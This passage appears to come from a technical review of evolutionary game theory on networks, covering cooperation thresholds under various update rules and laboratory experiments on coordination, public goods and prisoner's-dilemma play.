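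The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k, that everyone has the same number of neighbours, that no two neighbours of a player are linked to each other, and that players use death-birth updating. Later proofs removed some of these assumptions. For a population of any size in which everyone has k neighbours, Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, give the exact condition:

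b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio is 98/23, or 4.26. With 20 neighbours each it is 32.7, and with 50 no ratio is enough. Selection cannot favour cooperation when N is at most 2k, as in a group of eight where everyone has four neighbours. The formula holds on every network with equal degrees and does not include clustering, so the assumption about triangles does not matter for the donation game.

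### The update rule

Whether copying favours cooperation depends heavily on the update rule. The table gives the condition for a large population in which everyone has k neighbours, under six update rules that Allen and Nowak compare.

| Update rule | What happens in each step | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random player copies a neighbour, preferring high earners | k |
| Imitation | As above, but the player may also keep its own strategy, and is likelier to if it earned well | k + 2 |
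| Pairwise comparison | A random player looks at one random neighbour and is likelier to copy it the more it earned by comparison | No ratio is enough |
| Birth-death | A player from anywhere in the population, most often a high earner, passes its strategy to a random neighbour | No ratio is enough |
| Birth-death, payoffs affect survival | A random player passes its strategy to a neighbour, most often a low earner | k |
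| Death-birth, payoffs affect survival | A player from anywhere, most often a low earner, copies a random neighbour | No ratio is enough |

Under pairwise comparison, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits, and only the cooperator bears the cost. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the same vacant place, and usually not of each other, so the cooperator can keep its advantage. Cooperation can gain when payoffs decide between several neighbours of one player. The last two rows of the table show that this matters, rather than the order of birth and death.

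A farmer whose crop has failed and who looks at the neighbours' fields before planting again is close to death-birth updating. A farmer who compares this year's harvest with the one next door is using pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison seems at least as natural, but in this model it never favours cooperation, however large the benefit.

The same method covers any game between two players with two strategies. Selection favours A over B if σ × (payoff of A against A) + (payoff of A against B) exceeds (payoff of B against A) + σ × (payoff of B against B). In a large population where each player has k neighbours, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death-birth updating and 1 under pairwise comparison. In the snowdrift game with b = 1.25, c = 1 and four neighbours, σ is 5/3 under death-birth updating, and selection favours cooperation because the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.25. Under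 pairwise comparison the left side falls to 1, so selection favours defection. In Hauert and Doebeli's earlier simulations, where payoffs strongly affected copying, lattices often harmed cooperation in this game. Results for weak selection can therefore be the opposite of those from simulations of the same game.

### Meeting times on any network

There was no exact treatment of networks with hubs and uneven degrees until *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gave a condition for when copying favours cooperation on any network under weak selection. The paper traces strategies backwards in time. A player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, so the ancestry of a strategy is a random walk over the network. Two players' ancestries eventually meet at a common ancestor. The longer that takes on average,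 the more time the two players spend with different strategies.

Let t_n be the average time that two walks need to meet if they start at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with players two steps away. It pays the cost all the time, while a competitor pays only when it cooperates too, so the cooperator's extra cost is proportional to t2. The cooperator receives benefits from players one step away. The competitor receives them from players who are three steps away from the cooperator, and so are less likely to share its strategy. The cooperator's extra benefit is proportional to t3 − t1. Selection therefore favours cooperation if t3 is larger than t1 and

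b/c > t2/(t3 − t1)

Where everyone has k neighbours, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives t1 = N − 1, t2 = N − 2 and t3 = N + N/k − 3. These values reproduce the formula for finite populations. For four players in a row, the equations for the meeting times give t1 = 2.52, t2 = 1.52 and t3 = 2.90, so the threshold is 1.52/0.38, or 4. Linking the two end players turns the row into a ring with N = 2k, where no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation.

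Cooperation cannot gain on a star either. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and the outer players, so one step and three steps lead to the same places and t1 equals t3. More directly, when the hub updates, the outer players compete to be copied. They all get the same from the hub, so those who cooperate end up with c less than those who don't. When an outer player updates, it can only copy the hub.

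Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2, because players here copy, and a cooperating hub whose outer players have copied it can earn more than the neighbouring hub. The same kind of link did harm in the snow example, where players calculated. Linking two outer players instead of the hubs gives a threshold of 3. If many stars have all their hubs linked to one another, the threshold falls to 3/2, which is below the average degree of 2.

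Allen and colleagues calculated the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation on 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Such a threshold exists on 71 per cent of them, and it always exceeds the average degree. On the rest, selection can instead favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm one's neighbours. Average degree is a poor guide to the threshold on any particular network, since even two networks of six players with the same list of degrees can have different thresholds.

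### Strong ties

Links can also differ in strength, with players interacting with and copying some neighbours more than others. Allen and colleagues found that cooperation does best where pairs of players are strongly tied to each other. The key factor is the chance that a partner picked according to tie strength would pick the player back. On many networks the threshold is roughly 1 divided by the average of this chance.

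Suppose everyone in a large population has ten neighbours. If all ties are equal, the chance is 1/10 and the threshold is 10. If everyone spends half their time with one partner and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the threshold falls to 3.6. Even when everyone is linked to everyone, copying can favour cooperation if each player has a strong enough tie to one special partner. With 100 players, that tie must be more than 12 times as strong as an ordinary one.

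*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) simplifies the condition for networks on which everyone spends the same total time interacting, however they divide it. The threshold is the same as on a network with equal degrees, with k replaced by an effective degree. Each player's effective number of neighbours is 1 divided by the chance that two independent choices of partner fall on the same person. For a player who spends half the time with one partner and splits the rest equally among nine others, that chance is 0.25 + 9 × (1/18)² = 0.278, so the effective number of neighbours is 1/0.278 = 3.6. The network's effective degree is a harmonic mean of these numbers, an average in which small ones count most. It gives more weight to players whose ancestries take longer to meet again after they separate.

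Because small numbers dominate a harmonic mean, a few sparsely connected parts of a network can offset very dense ones. If a large ring and an equally large complete network are joined by very weak ties, the average degree is enormous, but the effective degree is the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity, which is 4. So a population in which half the members interact with everyone in their half can support cooperation as well as a square lattice. Likewise, if hubs on a scale-free network have the same total time for interaction as other members and must divide it among more contacts, the threshold is usually close to the harmonic mean of the effective numbers of neighbours, well below the average degree.

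### Group public goods games

Wang and Su applied meeting times to the group public goods game, in which each player hosts a group with its neighbours. A contributor pays c into each group it belongs to, and its payoff is the average over its groups. The star network illustrates why the results differ sharply from those for pairwise games.

An outer player on a star belongs to two groups, its pair with the hub and the hub's group, which includes everyone. Under death-birth updating, payoffs matter only when the hub updates and the outer players compete to be copied. The outer players all receive the same share of the hub's pool and the same benefit from whatever the hub puts into their pairs. An outer player who contributes gives 2c in total and gets back rc/2 from its own pair, so it earns more than a free rider when r > 4, regardless of the number of outer players.

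Contributing is less of a sacrifice here than in the donation game, because each player gets back part of what it contributes. On a star with nine outer players, an outer player who contributes gets back rc/2 from the pair and rc/10 from the hub's group, which together exceed the 2c it put in if r is above 3.33. The hub gets back more than it put in at a lower r. Between 3.33 and 4, players who maximised their own payoffs would all contribute, but copying still favours not contributing. Copying therefore favours contributing on the star only at values of r where contributing is already in every player's own interest.

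On other networks, copying supports contributions even when players get back less than they put in. The table gives thresholds for networks with very many outer players. A ceiling fan is a star whose outer players are also linked in pairs. The last column shows the r at which an outer player gets back as much as they contribute.

| Network | Donation game, death-birth: b/c | Group game, death-birth: r | Group game, pairwise comparison: r | Contributing pays for itself: r |
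|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | No ratio is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars, hubs linked | 5/2 | 1.82 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Many stars, all hubs linked | 3/2 | 4/3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ceiling fan | 8 | 3.38 | 5.25 | 4.5 |

On a large lattice where everyone has eight neighbours, players get back more than they put in from their own contribution only when r exceeds 9, but death-birth updating favours contributing once r exceeds about 5.79. Clustering lowers the threshold in the group game under death-birth updating because players share groups with their neighbours' neighbours, whom they also compete with. Clustering does little to help cooperation under pairwise comparison, where players compete with their direct neighbours.

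Wang and Su also computed thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. In the group game, about 99 per cent have a threshold of 30 or less under each of pairwise comparison, birth-death and death-birth updating. The complete network is the only one on which contributing is never favoured, because everybody gets the same from every pool and free riders avoid the cost of contributing. In the donation game, no network supports cooperation under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, 52 per cent of networks do not support it, and only 32 per cent have a modest threshold.

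The group game is thus much less sensitive to the update rule. But a cut-off of 30 is high for groups of at most eight players, because contributors always get back more than they put in once r is above 8. The same caution applies to Wang and Su's calculations for real networks. For 16 tribes in New Guinea with an average of 7.25 links each, the thresholds are between about 13 and 17, depending on the details of the model. The average group has about eight members, so at these thresholds a contributor typically gets back more than they put in. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such societies.

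### Uneven contacts and changing links

Allen, Lippner and Nowak proved that birth-death updating rules out cooperation in the donation game on networks without self-interaction where everyone has the same total contact time. They left open whether other patterns of contact could favour cooperation. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that they can. If a network has at least six players and some path visits all of them, one can choose the strengths of the ties so that selection favours cooperation at any b/c above 1. When b is no larger than c, cooperation has no advantage, whatever the ties.

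The proof relies on players who influence others without being influenced much themselves. Suppose six players, A to F, are in a row. A interacts only with B, but B spends nearly all its time with C, so A always passes its strategy to B and B almost never passes one back. In time, A, B and C all share A's strategy, and D, E and F all share F's. If C and D have only a weak tie, the two trios compete almost as units. Each member of a cooperating trio earns b − c, while members of a defecting trio earn nothing.

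A row of five players is too short to contain two such trios, and its threshold is never below 7. Thresholds close to 1 also require some ties to be vastly stronger than others. Nearly all copying then takes place between players who already use the same strategy, so a takeover can take a very long time. The result shows that birth-death updating does not always defeat cooperation, but few real groups are likely to have contacts this lopsided.

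*Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions* (2025) extends the theory to contacts that change over time. Players can copy anyone they ever interact with but play only with their current partners. Selection still favours cooperators if they earn more on average than a random player two steps away. The calculation now needs the probability that two players' ancestries have met by each moment, because a shared ancestor helps cooperation only if the related players are interacting at the time.

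Changing links can reverse the ranking of networks. In *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* (2026), a fixed scale-free network needs a higher b/c to favour cooperation than a network with equal degrees. Scale-free networks do better when only a random subset of links is active at a time and the subset is redrawn every few generations. The effect also appeared with two other ways of generating changing links. Earlier simulations found that hubs helped cooperation on fixed networks, so the effect of hubs seems to depend on how players copy and how long links last.

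Other models vary how often players update or how large the benefit of cooperation is. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) finds that the threshold on large uneven networks is close to the average degree if everyone updates equally often. It is lower if well-connected players update less often than their neighbours, and higher if they update more often. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), the benefit of cooperation can switch between two values during play. When the switches follow a fixed rule, they always lower the threshold in the donation game under death-birth updating, but make no difference in the snowdrift game.

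### What weak selection buys

Weak selection makes these proofs possible because one can work out the players' ancestries as if payoffs had no effect, then add payoffs as a small correction. In the donation game, it is enough to follow pairs of players, and a population of 100 has 4,950 pairs. With stronger selection, one may have to follow every arrangement of cooperators and defectors, and working out which strategy selection favours is NP-hard.

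The formulas remain useful somewhat beyond the weak-selection limit. Allen and colleagues' formula was accurate in simulations on four kinds of network with 100 players when cooperating lowered a player's reproductive rate by 2.5 per cent, which is about the reduction measured for one cooperative behaviour in yeast. People who play for money in a laboratory may respond to payoffs much more strongly.

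Even under weak selection, the number of equations grows quickly with the population. A standard method took six minutes to solve them for a random network of 150 players. McAvoy (2026), in *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, uses the equations' regular structure to solve them for a Facebook network of 2,312 people in three minutes on a laptop. A random network of 4,000 takes about 26 minutes. The meeting times depend only on the network, so a researcher can test many versions of the donation game on it with little extra computation.

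A threshold also marks only where selection starts to help cooperators, not how much it helps them after that. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that this matters for ranking networks, because one network may have a lower threshold than another and still give a cooperator a worse chance of taking over once b/c is well above both thresholds.

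## Laboratory tests of equilibrium predictions

If people calculate instead of copying others, equilibrium theory should describe their behavior, but it often allows several equilibria on the same network. Experimenters can see whether people reach an equilibrium, and which one, by setting the links and paying participants based on their results. The theory makes sharper predictions when a new action has to spread from a few players or when players know little about the network.

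### How far a new action spreads

In the coordination game of the first section, a player does best to adopt standard B once more than 40 per cent of their neighbours use it. Suppose everybody on an endless line uses A, and then two adjacent players switch to B. The players on either side of the pair each have one neighbour out of two using B, so they switch too. Their outer neighbours switch in the next round, and B takes over the line. If the threshold were 50 per cent, one neighbour out of two would not be enough, and B would never spread.

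Suppose players adopt an action once a certain share of their neighbours has adopted it. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) defines a network's contagion threshold as the largest such share at which the action can still spread from a finite group to everyone. The threshold is 1/2 on a line but 1/4 on a square lattice with four neighbours each, because a player beside a straight-edged block of adopters has only one neighbour in it. An action B with a required share between 1/4 and 5/12 spreads along the line but stalls on this lattice. Adding neighbours can raise the threshold, to 3/8 if lattice players also interact with their diagonal neighbours and to 5/12 if they interact with all 24 players within two steps, counting diagonal steps. B can spread in the 24-neighbour case.

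No network has a threshold above 1/2. If players adopted an action only when more than half of their neighbours had, every new adopter would have more links to adopters than to non-adopters. Each adoption would then reduce the number of links between the two groups. That number is finite at the start and cannot fall below zero, so the spread must stop.

Groups that mostly interact among themselves can stop an action from spreading. Morris measures a group's cohesion by the member with the smallest share of neighbours inside the group. If every member has more than 60 per cent of their neighbours inside, fewer than 40 per cent of anyone's neighbours can be adopters, and the group keeps A. Take a long row of three-person households, where each person is linked to the other two and to one person in the household on either side. In any two adjoining households, everyone has three of their four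 neighbours inside the pair, so the pair keeps A even if everyone else in the row has B. Morris proves that whenever an action cannot spread from any finite group, sufficiently cohesive groups are the reason.

On the four-neighbour lattice, only infinite blocks are cohesive enough to stop B, because any finite group has a member at its top right corner who has at most two of their four neighbours inside the group. If a few players all over the lattice start with B by chance, they can break up the large blocks. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that B would then take over whenever players need less than half of their neighbours to play B in order to switch. The pairs of households would still not switch to B.

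### Cautious and efficient standards

When two standards compete, one is usually the better choice for a player whose neighbours are evenly split. Economists call this standard risk-dominant. A player needs at most half of their neighbours to use it before preferring it, so it can spread along a line or a ring even if everyone would earn more with the other standard.

*Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1998 experiment by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus that fits this prediction. Each participant played a coordination game with two others, either in a closed group of three or on a ring of eight. The closed groups quickly agreed on the action that paid everyone most, while the rings eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A cautious player in a closed group can affect only two people, but on a ring cautious play can spread from neighbor to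 neighbor.

Later results were less uniform. When 16 players had four neighbours each, people on a ring, which has many triangles, reached the efficient outcome more often than people on a lattice, which has none. Cassar (2007) found that people coordinated on the efficient action most reliably on a small-world network. *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) cites an experiment by Boun My and colleagues in which the pattern of interaction made no significant difference. The ring therefore tends to lead people to the cautious action, but other features of an experiment can outweigh this tendency.

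### Players who know only their degree

In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, players know only their own degree and how common each degree is among the people they may meet. Suppose also that neighbours' degrees are unrelated to one's own. A player with four neighbours then expects the same of each neighbour as a player with three does. Under complements, the extra neighbour can only strengthen the reason to act, so if players with three neighbours act, players with four do too. Under substitutes, the extra neighbour can only weaken it. Every equilibrium in which players of the same degree behave alike therefore has a cut-off degree, with players above it acting under complements and players below it acting under substitutes.

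In a best-shot game where contributing costs 25/64, or about 0.39, and a neighbour is equally likely to have one link or two, players with one link contribute because a sure payoff of 0.61 is better than an even chance of 1. Players with two links do not contribute, because the chance that at least one neighbour contributes is 3/4. If everybody gains links, so that a neighbour is equally likely to have two or three, then in the new equilibrium players with two links contribute three-quarters of the time and players with three never do. The cut-off number of links for contributing rises, but the chance that any particular neighbour contributes falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

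Limited knowledge removes many equilibria, including those in which hubs provide a shared good and, under complements, those in which a small, separate group acts while a larger one does not. A game of substitutes with two actions then has only one equilibrium. Games of complements may still have several, because nobody wants to act if nobody else does.

The cut-off depends on what players believe about their neighbours. If players link only to others with the same degree, those at each degree play a separate game, and under complements any combination of active and inactive groups can be an equilibrium. The argument also relies on the number of active neighbours being what matters. If their share matters instead, an extra inactive neighbour lowers it.

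### Tests with five players

Charness and colleagues ran both kinds of game with 580 students in Innsbruck. In the game of substitutes, as in the snow game, participants earned 100 points if they or a neighbour acted, and acting cost 50 points. In the game of complements, staying out always earned 50 points, while acting earned 33.33 points for each neighbour who also acted, so acting earned more only if at least two neighbours acted.

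The first experiment used three networks of five players: a line, the same line with an extra link that joined its middle three players into a triangle, and a hub with three neighbours, one of whom had a further neighbour. Participants played 40 rounds, and for each round the computer drew new groups from a fixed set of ten people and assigned new positions.

When participants knew the network, the game of substitutes had several equilibria, some with two contributors and some with three. Two contributors would have earned the group 400 points instead of 350, but on all three networks people settled on the same equilibrium with three contributors. Individual choices matched it 87.6 per cent of the time. The share of groups in which all five members played it rose from 37 per cent in the first 20 rounds to 68 per cent in the last 20.

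The costlier equilibrium is safer on both the line and the triangle network because every player who does not contribute has two contributing neighbours. If one contributor fails to contribute, nobody else loses anything. Having two contributing neighbours is also the condition for stability in Bramoullé and Kranton's model. On the triangle network with only two contributors, three players can each lose 50 points if one of the two fails to contribute.

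In the game of complements, the line and hub networks have only one equilibrium, in which nobody acts, and 96 per cent of choices matched it. The triangle network has a second equilibrium, in which the three players in the triangle act and earn 66.67 each. Three of the four groups of ten people learned to play it. In the fourth, activity in the triangle had fallen to 11 per cent by the last ten rounds. People mostly chose the efficient equilibrium under complements but not under substitutes. Charness and colleagues suggest this is because everyone in the triangle gains from it, whereas in the game of substitutes different players prefer different equilibria.

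In other sessions, participants knew only their degree and the probability that the network included the triangle. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which participants chose to act.

| Degree | Substitutes, triangle 20% likely | Substitutes, triangle 80% likely | Complements, triangle 20% likely | Complements, triangle 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 93 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 28 | 60 | 18 | 31 |
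| 3 | 1 | 10 | 44 | 51 |

Activity fell with degree under substitutes and rose with it under complements, as Galeotti and colleagues predicted. Under substitutes, players with two links should contribute only when the triangle is likely, and most did. These players made more mistakes than the others, perhaps because they had less to lose from them.

When actions are complements and the triangle network is 80 per cent likely, it can be an equilibrium for players with two or three links to act. Many tried, but by the last ten rounds only 4 per cent of those with two links and 15 per cent of those with three were still acting. The experimenters then raised the probability to 95 per cent. Activity started close to the level among participants who knew they were on the triangle, but it fell over the rounds while theirs did not. Uncertainty about the network created little risk, since a player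 with two links would lose money in only about 7 per cent of rounds if everyone else with two or three links acted. Participants seem to have reacted to signs of caution in others, and a little doubt about the network made that caution spread more easily.

### More links and more triangles

Charness and colleagues then added one link to each of the three networks, so that on every network some players could gain by acting together. When the network was known, all four sets of participants reached the efficient equilibrium on the network with two triangles, three did on the network with one, and two did on the network with none. This suggests that clustering helps people coordinate. But the network without triangles had a ring of four players who all had to act for any of them to gain, while in a triangle three are enough. The number of players who have to act together may therefore explain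 part of the difference.

A third experiment used networks of 20 people who knew their degree but not their position. In theory, on every network either everyone with at least two links would act or nobody would. With 20 links, activity declined towards zero in two of the three groups. In those groups' last ten rounds, players with two links acted 2.5 per cent of the time and players with four links 62.5 per cent of the time. With 27 links, about nine in ten players with two links acted, as did nearly everyone with more. Rearranging the 27 links to create triangles had a far smaller effect than adding links. It raised activity among players with two links from 88 to 93 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

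### Shared goods and fixed positions

Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested Bramoullé and Kranton's local public good game with 300 people in Utrecht. Groups of four played on each of the six possible connected networks, which include the line, the ring, the star and the complete network. Participants could invest any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and investing more was no longer profitable once their own and their neighbours' investments totalled 1. They kept the same partners and position for 20 rounds, and after each round they saw what everybody had invested and earned.

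Groups did not often reach an equilibrium, though they did so much more often than chance would predict. People matched their investment to their neighbours' six to seven times as often as a whole group reached an equilibrium. When play converged, it was almost always to an equilibrium that the theory predicts to be stable. Players with more neighbours invested less, while attitudes to risk made no difference. Groups earned about 12 per cent less than they would have in the best equilibrium.

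Coordination was easiest on the star and the complete network. Players also earned the most on the complete network, although in theory the best equilibrium on the ring gives an average of 46.6 points, compared with 41.0 for any equilibrium on the complete network. A likely reason is that players on the ring average 46.6 points only if exactly two opposite players invest, while on the complete network it does not matter who invests.

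Participants' choices fitted the theory much better in the Innsbruck experiment than in the Utrecht one. Among other differences, the Innsbruck participants had two options instead of 101, and they changed position every round, so they shared the burden of contributing over time. In the stable equilibrium on a star in Utrecht, each outer player would invest fully and earn 14 points every round, while the centre earned 100. People may be less willing to play an equilibrium that always puts them at a disadvantage, and most positions in real networks do not rotate.

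### Effort on larger networks

Gallo and Yan (2015), in *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, tested Ballester and colleagues' prediction that when efforts are complements, each player's effort is proportional to their Bonacich centrality. The 234 participants, recruited online, chose an effort from 0 to 100 in each of 40 rounds and changed position every round. As with the two students in the linear model, everyone could earn more than in equilibrium if they all worked harder.

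On a ring of nine players, efforts settled between the equilibrium and the level that would have been best for the group. Adding a hub linked to everyone else brought efforts closer to equilibrium. On irregular networks of 15 and 21 players, the cooperation disappeared and average efforts matched the equilibrium at nearly every position, even though equilibrium efforts on the largest network ranged from 33 to 78. Everyone on a ring has the same role, so it is easy to agree that all should work harder, but on an irregular network it is unclear how much harder each player should work.

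Participants did not need to calculate anyone's centrality to get close to equilibrium, because players with more neighbours are usually more central. Gallo and Yan designed their 21-player network to separate the two. In equilibrium, the player in the middle, who has two neighbours, should work only as hard as the players at the edge, who have one, because an edge player's single neighbour works as hard as the middle player's two neighbours combined. Participants in the middle position worked harder than that, about as hard as others with two neighbours. They could see the whole network but acted as though only their number of neighbours mattered.

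Another experiment matched equilibrium less closely. It covered both complements and substitutes, on a random network and on one with a densely linked core. Participants' choices rose less steeply with centrality than theory predicts, and in three of the four treatments participants earned less than they would have in equilibrium.

### Colouring and voting

In a 2006 experiment by Michael Kearns and colleagues, each member of a group chose a colour, and the group succeeded only if no two neighbours in the network had the same one. Finding such a colouring is NP-complete in general with three or more colours. Everyone received the same payment, so nobody could profit from free riding, and any failure was a failure to coordinate. Charness and colleagues report that groups found the task harder on networks grown by preferential attachment, which have hubs, than on small-world networks or networks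 built from rings.

In the 2009 experiment, group members had to agree on one colour, but they differed in which colour earned them more. Agreement was easier on some networks than on others. Perhaps surprisingly, groups also did better when some members had extreme preferences, or when people knew that others had opposing incentives. On some networks, groups consistently agreed on the colour that a well-connected minority preferred.

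### Small groups and small stakes

The experiments by Charness and colleagues and by Gallo and Yan used groups of at most 21 people, while the contagion thresholds describe infinite populations, in which an action may need hundreds of steps to spread. In a five-player network, all players are within a few steps of each other, and one player who refuses to change actions can decide the outcome. The results for 20 players come from only three groups per network, so the contrast between 20 and 27 links is clear but the exact rates are uncertain.

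Mistakes also cost participants little. In Innsbruck they earned an average of 16 euros, including 5 for turning up, or less than 30 cents a round. Gallo and Yan paid about 9 cents a round. In Utrecht, the best position on a star earned about 52 cents a round more than the worst in the stable equilibrium. Someone who tries the risky action for a few rounds, hoping others will follow, loses very little, whereas a firm that adopts a standard nobody else uses may lose a great deal. With larger stakes, groups might therefore choose the safe equilibrium more often. Larger stakes could also lead people to think harder about the network than the players who based their choices on degree alone.

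Repeated play with the same partners can also lead people to depart from the one-round equilibrium. When Rosenkranz and Weitzel extended the game from 20 to 40 rounds on the ring and the complete network, collusion among three or four players became more common, mainly on the complete network.

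## Experiments on cooperation in fixed networks

Most of the games in the previous section have equilibria in which some people act. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more in the current round, so cooperation can last only if people copy others, reciprocate or care about more than their own payoff. Experimenters test whether the network helps by comparing people who keep the same neighbours for many rounds with people whose neighbours change every round. As in the simulations, participants usually make one choice per round that applies to all their neighbours.

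### The first lattice experiments

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, replaced the computer players of the lattice models with people. Each participant had four neighbours, and the benefit of cooperating was three times its cost. Cooperation fell below 30 per cent, and keeping the same neighbours did not raise it. Participants also often switched to an action that none of their neighbours was using, which is impossible for players who only copy. More of these switches went from cooperation to defection than the other way. Switches to defection are especially harmful because a cluster of cooperators stops protecting its members once one of them defects.

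Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed data from 400 people on four-by-four lattices, with fixed neighbours in 15 groups and neighbours that changed after each interaction in the other 10. They also found that the fixed lattice did not promote cooperation. This should have been expected on such small lattices. According to the exact formula for finite populations, with 16 players and four neighbours each, copying favours cooperation only if the benefit exceeds (16 − 2)/(16/4 − 2) = 7 times the cost.

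In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) used a larger lattice and followed Nowak and May's simulation as closely as they could. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 by 13 lattice with its opposite edges joined, so that everyone had eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector who met a cooperator earned 10, and every other payoff was 0. These payoffs match the simplified prisoner's dilemma used in the simulations, with T = 10/7, or about 1.43.

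The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds in which the computer reshuffled everybody each time, then 58 rounds with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation started above 50 per cent, settled at around 20 per cent after some 25 rounds, and stayed near that level while neighbours kept changing. When neighbours became fixed again, it jumped to 32 per cent but soon fell back. The students apparently saw that fixed neighbours gave them a chance to build up cooperation, and tried twice, but could not sustain it.

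To see whether the students copied their most successful neighbour, Grujić and colleagues simulated imitate-the-best on the same lattice with the same payoffs. Cooperation ended at zero or close to 100 per cent, never near 20. More than 70 per cent of the students' choices agreed with copying the best neighbour, but with only two actions, many choices will agree by chance. When the researchers moved each student's sequence of choices to a random position on the lattice, the agreement was about as high. In the questionnaire afterwards, no student said they had copied the best neighbour.

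The students' choices depended on their neighbours' previous choices and their own. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their eight neighbours had cooperated, and their chance of doing so was above one half if at least three had. Those who had just defected seldom cooperated, and if anything did so slightly less when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation. When neighbours changed every round, students who had just cooperated did not respond in this way, so those with fixed neighbours were probably reciprocating.

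In the first phase, 125 of the 169 students fitted the moody pattern, 41 defected always or most of the time whatever their neighbours did, and 3 cooperated always or most of the time. In the last phase, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9, and the three types earned about the same on average, so students had little reason to change type.

### Networks with more and fewer triangles

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that contributions declined in much the same way on five networks that differed in clustering, the extent to which a player's neighbours are linked to one another. Clustering might be expected to help if people cooperate when their neighbours do, because neighbours who are linked can encourage one another. The experiment consisted of 23 games, each played by 24 people recruited online. Everyone had five neighbours.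 In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute, and the computer multiplied each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and the five neighbours. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which everyone was linked to everyone else (clustering 1), to a random network (clustering 0.09).

Suri and Watts then replaced four of the 24 players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, without telling the other participants. On most of the networks, each person had exactly one such neighbour. People were conditional cooperators, giving more next to a generous program and less next to a selfish one. But they lowered their contributions for selfish neighbours as readily as they raised them for generous ones. Linked neighbours behaved more alike, and triangles strengthened this similarity, which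 helped where contributions were high and hurt where they were low. These effects cancelled out, so clustering did not change the average contribution.

In another series, the researchers put the generous programs side by side, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others were two links away. People with two generous neighbours gave more than those with none but less than those with one, perhaps because so much generosity tempted them to free ride. People two links away gave no more than usual, so cooperation did not spread from neighbour to neighbour as a new standard does in a coordination game.

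In a 2007 experiment with 18 players and an average of four neighbours, Cassar reported that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma differed between networks. Suri and Watts point out that the differences were about as large in the first 20 of the 80 rounds as at the end. Groups that cooperate more at the start tend to stay more cooperative, so the differences probably reflect who happened to be in each group.

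### 1,229 pupils on two networks

These results left open whether cooperation needs a bigger population, in which clusters have room to grow, or a network with hubs. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested both possibilities with 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 in 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. Of these, 625 played on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a scale-free network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were again 10, 7 and 0. Pupils had 20 seconds for each choice, and the screen showed what each neighbour had done in the previous round and how much that neighbour had earned per link. They played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 in which their neighbours changed but each pupil's number of neighbours did not.

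With fixed neighbours, cooperation began at about 60 per cent, fell quickly to about 40 and then slowly to about 30. It followed nearly the same course in both networks, even though simulations had predicted that hubs would be especially good for cooperation. When neighbours changed, cooperation was low from the start. A few pupils cooperated in more than 70 per cent of rounds and many in less than 20 per cent, but this spread was statistically indistinguishable between the networks. Cooperation showed no clear trend with the number of neighbours, although there were too few hubs to say much about them.

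The pupils were also moody conditional cooperators, on both networks and with two, three or four neighbours. Their choices showed no relation to the biggest gap in earnings between cooperators and defectors in their neighbourhood, even though they could see the figures on screen. Simulations in which hubs spread cooperation rely on players noticing that a hub earns more.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that pupils with fixed neighbours cooperated 37 per cent of the time on the lattice and 40 per cent on the scale-free network, averaged over all rounds. When their neighbours changed, the rates were 29 and 32 per cent. The fixed rounds always came first, when pupils had the least experience, so the experiment cannot show whether the difference of about eight points came from fixed neighbours or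 from inexperience.

### Why the network made no difference

Some of the same researchers had predicted the result earlier that year. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, took the moody rule measured in Madrid and simulated it with 10,000 players. If x is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the player cooperates with probability

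- 0.38 + 0.62x after cooperating
- 0.15 − 0.1x after defecting

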